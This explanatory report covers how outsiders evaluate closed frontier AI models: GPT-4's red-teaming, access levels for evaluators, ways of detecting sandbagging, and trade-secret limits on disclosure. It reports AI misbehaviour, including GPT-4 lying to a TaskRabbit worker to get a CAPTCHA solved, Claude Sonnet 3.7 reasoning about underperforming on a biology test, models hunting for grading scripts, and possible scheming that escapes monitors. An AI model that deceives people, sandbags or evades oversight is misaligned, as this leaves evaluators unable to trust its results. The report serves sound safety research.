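# Outside scrutiny of closed frontier AI models: who is shown non-public details, and on what terms

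## OpenAI's 2023 plan to show GPT-4's details to selected outsiders

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights and training details private. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Outsiders normally use a closed model only through a product such as ChatGPT or a paid interface for programmers. Most of what they know about how the company built the model, and how it behaved in the company's own tests, comes from what the company has published. A customer or regulator who wants to check a safety claim usually needs the company's cooperation, and the company decides who gets access and what they see.

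When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it described a plan to show non-public details to selected outsiders. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers how the model was made in only a few lines. GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text in public and licensed data, then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. The company gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the computing power used for training, the construction of the dataset or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

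### Auditing and advice

OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies" and referred readers to its system card, a companion document on the model's risks, for "some initial steps and ideas". Separately, it said it planned to make further technical details available to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety "against the scientific value of further transparency".

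The second sentence is about disclosure. An outsider who accepted the offer might have looked at the model's size or the make-up of its training data, and advised OpenAI on whether publishing these details would help science more than it helped rivals or criminals. This work doesn't require testing the model. OpenAI would still make the decision, and could choose to publish nothing.

OpenAI did not specify which "further technical details" it would share. It had just written that the report contained "no further details" on a list of subjects, so they were presumably items from that list. "Additional" probably means additional to the people who had already tested the model. OpenAI did not say how many outsiders it would consult, when, or how it would choose them, and it did not promise to publish their advice. It was *committed* to auditing but only *planned* to consult.

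Some early press coverage confused auditors with advisers. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI shares some data with outside auditors, then quoted OpenAI's words about weighing competition and safety, which come from the sentence about advice. Silicon Republic kept closer to the text and reported a plan to inform third parties who could advise OpenAI. The distinction matters because auditors and advisers do different work and report to different readers.

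| Role | What the person tries to find out | Who relies on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | What the company should do or publish | The company |
| Red-teamer | How an attacker could make the model misbehave | Mainly the company, which can then fix the fault |
| Evaluator | What the model can do, or how good the company's safety practices are | The company, and the public if the terms allow publication |
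| Auditor | Whether the company's claims or conduct meet a standard fixed beforehand | People outside the company |

"Evaluator" is the broadest of these words and covers any outside person or organisation that examines a model or a company's safety practices, including outside red-teamers. OpenAI uses the word "assessor".

OpenAI had pointed readers to its *GPT-4 System Card*, which says a good deal about testing and very little about auditing. The card describes outside red-teaming, as well as automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice that OpenAI ran on successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training). For the future, it recommends layered safeguards, tests that reflect real-world use and planning for sudden jumps in capability. It contains no auditing scheme. It names no auditor, sets no standard to audit against and gives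 nobody a right to publish, so the "initial steps" can only have been the outside testing.

### Who tested GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it for risks that same month. More than 50 took part, from fields that included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose them for their research or experience in an area of risk, and acknowledged that this introduced bias. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the selection method favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

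The red-teamers worked with early checkpoints, including one that OpenAI called GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had few safety measures. They also had later versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI reported that it ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. It did not describe giving the red-teamers the weights, the training data or the training method. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the red-teamers sent the model inputs and read its outputs, the most limited of several levels of access.

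Some red-teamers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more errors. Another red-teamer connected GPT-4 to tools that searched the literature, looked up molecules, planned chemical syntheses and checked whether a supplier sold a given compound. Given a harmless leukaemia drug, this system found similar compounds for sale, and OpenAI warned that the same steps could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. When the red-teamer tried to order one of the compounds the system had found, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the red-teamer's home for reasons OpenAI could not establish. OpenAI used the red-teamers' findings to train the model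 to refuse more requests, such as those for instructions on making dangerous chemicals.

One organisation had a narrower job. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help. ARC wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, hand tasks to copies of itself and write out a chain of thought, meaning the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. (Companies now often hide this text from ordinary users or show them a summary.)

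In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. From the reply alone, an evaluator would know only that the model had produced a false statement. The chain of thought is better evidence that the falsehood was part of a plan to get past the question, which is why evaluators came to ask for access to it.

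ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But OpenAI had not let ARC fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for the task, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. ARC also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. The outside test that dealt most directly with loss of control was therefore run on weaker models than the one OpenAI released. ARC published its own update on the work on 17 March, three days after the release, and METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC's evaluation team,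 still lists it.

The outsiders most similar to the advisers in OpenAI's plan were a group of forecasters. OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between developers and weaken their safety standards, which it called acceleration risk. It recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked how the timing, publicity and commercial form of the release would affect that risk. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months and launching more quietly would both reduce it. OpenAI published the prediction but didn't explain how much it influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's question was about releasing the model rather than publishing its training details, and it gave no sign that the forecasters had seen any of those details.

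### The reaction, and OpenAI's case for secrecy

None of this testing addressed the complaint that spread fastest, which was about OpenAI's silence on GPT-4's training data. Ben Schmidt, a former history professor working at Nomic AI, made this complaint in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), a thread he posted on the day of the release. He argued that training data shapes a model's output, so people deciding where not to use a model need to know which biases its data contain. He noted that OpenAI had used Reddit upvotes as a sign of quality for GPT-2's data, then used the resulting collection as a standard for filtering a much larger web crawl for GPT-3. Schmidt and his colleagues had mapped public re-creations of these datasets and easily found awful material. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had filtered such material out.

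Schmidt also doubted that OpenAI had given all its reasons. Artists were then suing Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset in which people could look up their own pictures. A company that hides its training data is harder to sue. Schmidt was inferring that this motivated OpenAI and offered no inside evidence, but the incentive does exist.

Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported the views of other researchers. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought OpenAI was simply protecting its place in the market. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, accepted that a firm may fairly stop competitors from copying its model, but he worried that outside researchers could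 not propose fixes when the model goes wrong if they don't know how it works.

OpenAI's defence came mostly from Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. He told The Verge, a technology news site, that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other firms wanted to do the same. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that giving AI away made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

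Sutskever's own account suggests that safety had rather little to do with the secrecy about GPT-4, although the technical report had listed safety and competition together, as if they were equally important. Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported him as saying that competition was the main reason for secrecy and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. A month later he took a similar line in a talk at Stanford. According to the summary that accompanies Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that open models prevent a concentration of power in the hands of their builders, but called it irresponsible to release powerful *future* models openly and described current capability as not that high.

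Sutskever was also defending something broader than the decision his critics had attacked. His argument against giving AI away applies best to the weights, since anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Schmidt and Luccioni wanted information about how OpenAI had made the model, and some of that information is much more dangerous than the rest. Kahn's list of what OpenAI withheld includes the number of chips and the carbon footprint, and the carbon footprint seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

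A better argument for OpenAI's position comes from the company's worry about acceleration. If details of size, data and method help rivals catch up, and a closer race makes everyone less careful, then commercial secrecy also protects safety. I think this argument has some force, but it would justify almost any trade secret, and the company making the judgment profits from secrecy. That is a good reason to have someone else weigh secrecy against disclosure, as the plan for third-party advisers appeared to offer.

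### What became of the plan

A search on the passage's wording found no later document in which OpenAI names the advisers, explains how it chose them or reports what they recommended. This is only weak evidence that the consultation never took place, because advisers bound to confidentiality would leave little public trace. OpenAI was willing to name some outsiders, though. In the report, it thanked 41 expert testers by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. In the system card, it thanked another group for comments on drafts. It did not indicate that anyone in either group had advised it on disclosure.

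OpenAI's public account of its training data changed little, whatever advice the company received. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on how much they disclose. In May 2024, its *OpenAI* page on GPT-4 gave the company zero for information on data licences, because the technical report's one sentence about public and licensed data did not break the data down. In December 2025, CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it zero for information on how it acquires data. OpenAI's description of the data behind two newer models, o3 and o4-mini, again listed public information and material from third parties, and added information from users, human trainers and researchers.

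Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then conceded part of the critics' point. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2025, he said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that opinion would turn against openness.

Meanwhile, outsiders gained more access to the companies in another way. By spring 2026, METR had reviewed two reports by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. One of METR's staff had also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems, under agreements on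 what they may see and publish.

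## What an outsider can be shown, from the public interface to the weights

Prompting alone can't settle some questions about a model, though it revealed plenty of faults to the experts who tested GPT-4 before its release. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hundred hard questions about dangerous biology and it gets most of them wrong. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but be trained by its developer to withhold the answers. It may also have detected signs that this is a test and answered wrongly because of what a high score would lead to, which researchers call sandbagging. The score is the same in all three cases, and how well the evaluator can tell them apart depends on what the developer provides.

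Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the terms that later papers have built on. They took three from software testing and added "outside-the-box" themselves.

- Black-box access lets the evaluator choose inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gave to its words.
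- White-box access opens the whole model: its weights, the internal signals it produces while it processes a text, and the means to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

White-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which in turn includes everything in black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so someone with a full copy of the weights still can't look through the training data or ask why the company chose it.

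Later papers divide black-, grey- and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the chain of thought as part of black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it under grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also count access to training data as white-box. Charnock and colleagues count at least the simpler forms of fine-tuning as grey-box, but Casper and colleagues' table of techniques rules out fine-tuning at that level. So a reader of an evaluation report that mentions only "grey-box access" can't tell whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model or only read its chain of thought.

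### Prompts and answers

With black-box access, an evaluator can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, have a program try many variations of a prompt, or reuse attacks that worked on other models. The public product is poorly suited to this because its safety filters obscure what the underlying model can do, and its usage limits may keep the evaluator from collecting enough answers for a sound statistical result. Charnock and colleagues list better forms of black-box access, all of which need the company's help: checkpoints from training, the raw chain of thought, the option to turn off the safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

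An evaluator would naturally start by putting the biology questions to the helpful-only version. If it scores well where the release version failed, the model has the knowledge and the safety training was probably holding it back. If it fails too, the evaluator can ask the questions once plainly and once alongside a document that warns of consequences for a high score. A lower score with the document is evidence of sandbagging.

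Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment of this sort on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025. According to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*, the testers in effect threatened the model with "unlearning", a procedure for removing knowledge, if it performed too well. In one version of the test, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation 33% of the time. In one run, the model reasoned that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and that it should probably not show too much knowledge. It drafted several wrong answers, then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly.

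Models that answered without a reasoning step mentioned evaluations in at most 1% of cases, possibly only because they wrote less for Apollo to read. The absence of a mention is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test, though a mention in its chain of thought is good evidence that it has.

The rate also depends heavily on the test and the model. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported 1–2% for Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Some models searched the test environment for the grading script. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. If that holds generally, some of the good behaviour evaluators observe occurs because the model recognises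 the test. Apollo Research (2026) concluded that external evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with this.

Casper and colleagues had already made a broader complaint about black-box evaluation. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators follow hunches about which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and they can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, similarly said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure that results apply much beyond the settings tested.

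### Output probabilities and further training

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. It then picks one piece, usually a likely one. An ordinary user sees only that piece, but an evaluator who can see the log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) can tell how likely the right answer was even when the model gave a wrong one. Charnock and colleagues note that this makes estimates of a model's abilities more accurate, because the evaluator doesn't have to infer the probabilities from repeated samples.

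The biology test shows why this is useful. Over many four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that knows nothing should give the right option an average probability of about 25%. If it consistently gives much less than that, it is steering away from correct answers, which it could hardly do without some information about which ones they are. A model that sandbags cautiously could still stay close to 25% and look ignorant.

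Fine-tuning is harder to evade. The evaluator trains the model on correct answers to some of the questions, then tests it on others. If a little training produces a large improvement across subjects the training didn't cover, the model probably had the knowledge already. The Alignment Research Center could not try this on GPT-4. The method can mislead, though. Too much training teaches the model new things, so the evaluator is no longer measuring a hidden ability, and too little may fail to reveal one.

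Even a clear result shows the evaluator that the model could have answered but does not explain why it scored low. The low score could have come from safety training, a habit of giving vague answers on sensitive subjects, or the model's recognition that it was being tested.

### Inside the model

Modern language models process text through many layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. An evaluator with white-box access can record the activations and look for patterns that accompany a particular state, such as the model giving an answer that it internally represents as false. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained on labelled examples to detect such a pattern. White-box access also provides gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input or a weight changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to search for an input that breaks the safeguards,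 with much less guessing than in a black-box attack.

For the biology questions, the evaluator could train a probe to detect when the model represents its situation as a test, then weaken that pattern in the activations and ask the questions again. A higher score would be strong evidence that the model's recognition of the test had been suppressing its answers, a cause that probabilities and fine-tuning leave uncertain. It would not be proof, because weakening one pattern may disturb others.

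There is some direct evidence that deeper access helps. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier "auditing game" in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, it is unclear how much the weights contributed. The paper also cites a comparison in which white-box deception probes did only slightly better than black-box ones.

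Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with public weights or from laboratory exercises. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Some such access was planned by November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Goodfire, was to analyse model internals, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

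### Records, data and people

An evaluator with the finished model can investigate what it does now. Records of its training may explain how it came to behave that way, and records of its use may show whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Brundage and colleagues list what a company could make available. Besides the model itself and other technical items, the list includes minutes of board meetings, incident reports, logs of how the company allocated its computing power, approval emails, and user complaints. It also includes interviews with staff and executives, attendance at meetings, and casual conversations with employees. They consider whole companies as well as models because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

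Several of these items are relevant to the biology questions. The company's own test results might include a much higher score on the same material, perhaps from a checkpoint with fewer safeguards. The training data might contain the test questions, in which case a high score would mean little. The logs of internal use might be the most useful record. If the model has been helping the company's own biologists with problems of the same difficulty, it has the ability it failed to show in the test.

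Between July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and the two researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported.

A company may also give evaluators an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, in place of the records. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation commits the company to a claim it could later regret if the claim were false, but the evaluator has not seen the results and can only pass on the company's word.

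Full access to documents has a similar weakness, because the company keeps the documents. An evaluator has to confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. An evaluator who reads a thousand logs of honest behaviour can't tell from them whether the company has withheld others.

### Three access levels

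Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for the evaluation, because an evaluator with every internal document but no time to read them is not much better off than one with none. They divide the information into four types: training data, the way the company deploys the model, its internal tests and its safeguards. For each type they describe a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive disclosure. With internal tests, for example, a minimal disclosure is a set of assertions by the company, a substantial one describes the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one consists of the full reports and transcripts.

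They then combine the three elements into access levels. Each level includes what the levels above it in the table provide.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; chain of thought; a switch for the safety filters | Topics included in and left out of the training data; standing instructions given to the model; assertions about internal tests; the safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
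| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, responses of the safety filters | Configuration of the model's tools; detailed account of how the company tested it | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing, the safety filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data and how the company selected it; full internal test reports; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

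Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capabilities, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They consider it clear that companies can already provide AL2. They also use the levels to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what this involves. They interpret AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

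For the biology questions, AL1 lets the evaluator rule out refusal and look for sandbagging in the chain of thought. AL2 adds the fine-tuning test. The evaluator would need AL3 to look in the activations for signs that the model has recognised the test, and to check the result against the company's full reports.

However, a single level can hide uneven access, because Charnock and colleagues allow a company to give more access on one element than on another. They also say the elements don't really substitute for each other. A backdoor may be easy to find in the weights but nearly impossible to find by prompting, even for someone who has read the entire dataset. More access on one element can still partly make up for less on another. Log-probabilities, for instance, let an evaluator reach a statistically sound result from fewer samples, which helps when the deadline is short. An evaluation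 report that listed the three elements separately would be more informative than one that gave only "AL2".

### How long the evaluator has, and which version

In 2025, companies most clearly missed the requirement to give evaluators enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so both releases fell short of the lowest access level on time.

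In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software that lets a model work on long tasks, or repeat a run that went wrong. This matters a great deal for the biology questions, because after a low first score, evaluators need further rounds to rule out refusal, vary the setting and fine-tune the model. A longer window has drawbacks too. Company staff must support the evaluators for longer, the release may slip, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that the released version differs from the one they tested.

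Even outsiders who get ample time to test a model before release may start too late. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint can miss scheming, which Apollo defines as covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend while concealing intentions or abilities from them. In Apollo's account, a scheming model escapes detection at the end of training only if two conditions hold. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing visibly wrong while the developer has effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for researchers to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier in training, one of these conditions might not hold yet. For example, the model might reason openly about gaming its training, then stop several weeks later. An evaluator who had seen checkpoints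 from before and after the change would want to know why it happened.

Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training run itself, in three ways that need progressively different kinds of material:

- In checkpoint evaluations, they test versions of the model from several points in training.
- In data inspections, they look at the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model.
- In process reviews, they read a record of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

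Here the evaluator could compare the model's answers to the biology questions over time. If the model answered 60 of the hundred correctly in March and 20 in April, the evaluator could ask for only the training data the company used between those dates. Safety training might explain the whole drop. If it didn't, the evaluator would have only a small amount of material to search for a reward that had encouraged wrong answers.

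The process review covers a danger that a reviewer could easily miss by looking only at the checkpoints and data. Suppose the company noticed the model reasoning about tests and responded by training it on examples of more agreeable reasoning. Each correction might be sensible, but after enough of them, the chain of thought could look clean because the company had selected for clean-looking reasoning. The kind of evidence that made the Sonnet 3.7 experiment so informative would then be much weaker.

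Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than at the end. It also says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so evaluators don't know exactly what to look for. Apollo planned to offer these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in persuading developers that they need them. But the argument doesn't depend on scheming being common. Testing the final model can't recover evidence that disappeared during training, and Apollo's reviews could run alongside training without delaying a release.

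Others want earlier tests for more ordinary reasons. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, favours testing at intervals across a model's life, including when a model in training beats the previous best on general tests and when a company adds tools to a released model. Companies also use their models internally before releasing them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), which covers OpenAI's November agreements, reports that some evaluators think a review at the end of development misses behaviour that appears in training or internal use.

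### When less access is enough

More access doesn't always give a better answer, and Goyal and colleagues tried to measure when it does. They treated an audit as a prediction problem and trained a probe in place of a human auditor. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, with the parameter count representing the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks: estimating how differently a model treats two groups, catching a developer that reports false outputs, and detecting lies by language models.

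The lie-detection task is closest to the biology example. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They took replies from conversations in which the models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

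Most of the benefit came from access to the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 examples, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 examples. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, which was also the only model where deeper layers kept improving the score.

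Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on kinds of lies that had not been in the training examples. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new kinds, which was very similar to sandbagging on the biology questions, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. On these lies the probes did no better than chance, scoring 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, and extra access tended to make them worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the probes to learn features specific to the lies they had trained on. An evaluator who has full access to the activations but lacks good examples of sandbagging, which the fine-tuning test does not need, may therefore get a confident but worthless reading from a probe.

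For the fairness task, internal access added very little. The probes had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries. With all but the smallest probes, adding queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is because the gap is by definition a difference between average outputs, so anyone who can collect enough outputs can estimate it.

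This supports an earlier argument by one of the three researchers. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the minimum necessary for an audit and said that full access to the development process is often unnecessary. They argued that an output is definitely something the system did, whereas source code and training data are less conclusive evidence of how it behaves. A black-box test also costs less, exposes no trade secrets directly, and can stay the same when the company replaces the model.

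Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit like a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn it. The auditor can then calculate how much access is needed. The yearly bias audit that New York City requires for automated hiring tools addresses a question narrow enough for this approach. Cen and Alur don't claim that black-box access is enough for every purpose, since it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence a court would need.

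For the fairness and false-output tasks, Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers with five input numbers, which are very different from a frontier language model. Their charts show the best of the 64 runs, which makes the probes look somewhat better than an auditor with one attempt could expect. However, a better method might learn more from the same access.

A black-box fairness audit also assumes that the company returns the model's real answers. In the false-output task, the developer replied to some queries with the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by another 0.05.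 For an auditor without access to those internals, a simpler defence is to send some queries through ordinary customer accounts, where the company has more trouble telling an audit from normal use.

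## What companies keep back, and what disclosure could cost them

A company that shows an evaluator its training data or incident records loses some control over where that information goes. The potential harm to the company depends on what leaks. Someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely, whereas a leaked release date stops mattering once the product is out.

### What developers publish now

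The broadest public measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main model in mid-2025. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). By then, the leading companies had replaced the models it scored.

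Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41 out of 100. Anthropic scored 46 (one passage gives 43), Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 14. Thirty-four of the questions concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 points on these. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

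The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers then changed the test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, so harder questions explain part of the fall.

The differences between companies are more informative than the fall. IBM scored on all 34 questions about inputs. Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, scored on every question about computing power and said its models cost around $7–8 million to build. A company can therefore keep its weights private and still publish these figures. But neither IBM nor Writer is competing to build the most capable model, and rivals would learn more from the same figures for a leading model.

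### How trade-secret law treats sharing

Much of what companies withhold could qualify as a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, requires that the information actually be secret, that its owner have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that it have economic value because it is secret. The definition comes from the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021) and extends to methods, designs, code and compilations in any form. Weights, training methods and datasets can all fit this definition.

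A company can share a trade secret and still be taking "reasonable measures" to protect it. Under the Restatement of Torts (1939), an influential summary of American case law, an owner may tell employees and others "pledged to secrecy" without losing protection (*Section 757, comment b*). An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement has made such a pledge. If the evaluator then publishes the secret without consent, that is misappropriation under the United States Code, and the company can sue.

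A company that publishes a trade secret loses the legal protection for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide test data, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an owner loses his property right in a secret when he reveals it to the public, or to people with no duty to protect it.

Trade-secret law gives a company a good reason to refuse publication but much less reason to refuse access to a careful evaluator. But the right to sue is an imperfect safeguard. A court can't make rivals forget what they have read, and a small non-profit evaluator could not pay for a large loss. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. The law doesn't protect a company from a rival that works out its methods by lawful reverse engineering.

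In a footnote in the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court also limited what counts as the loss of a trade secret. If disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court reasoned, the company loses profits because customers value the product less, not because it has lost an advantage over its competitors. By the same reasoning, if an AI company loses customers after an evaluator reports dangerous behaviour, those lost sales are not the loss of a trade secret. The footnote dealt with claims against the government, though, and an evaluator's confidentiality agreement can cover much more than trade secrets.

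From 1978, the pesticide law in that case opened safety test results to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes confidential. A similar rule that disclosed test results and protected training methods would suit AI fairly well. The main difficulty is that some AI test results are dangerous in themselves. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a toxin could help a poisoner much more than a study of a pesticide's effect on fish, which is mostly useful for protecting fish.

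A company that claims a trade secret also has to identify it. In early March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI said that its dataset sources, sizes and cleaning methods were all trade secrets. According to SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data*, xAI argued that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

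Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had offered generalities and had not shown what made its own datasets special. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. This suggests that publishing a summary does a company little harm, though it could also mean that a company can comply without telling its rivals much.

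The ruling was preliminary. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI's example is believable for an unusual dataset that a rival could buy, but much less so for a crawl of the public web, which any large developer can make for itself.

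### The inventory of secrets

The law treats many of these secrets alike, but they differ in who could exploit them and in how much an evaluator needs them. The claims in this table are invented examples of what a company might say.

| What the company keeps back | Main harm from disclosure | A safety claim outsiders can't check without it | Conflict between secrecy and scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
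| Training methods and architecture | Rivals copy them | "We never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning" | Strong for rewards, slight for architecture |
| Training data | Rivals copy or buy it; copyright holders sue | "We removed dangerous biology, and the test questions were not in the data" | Strong |
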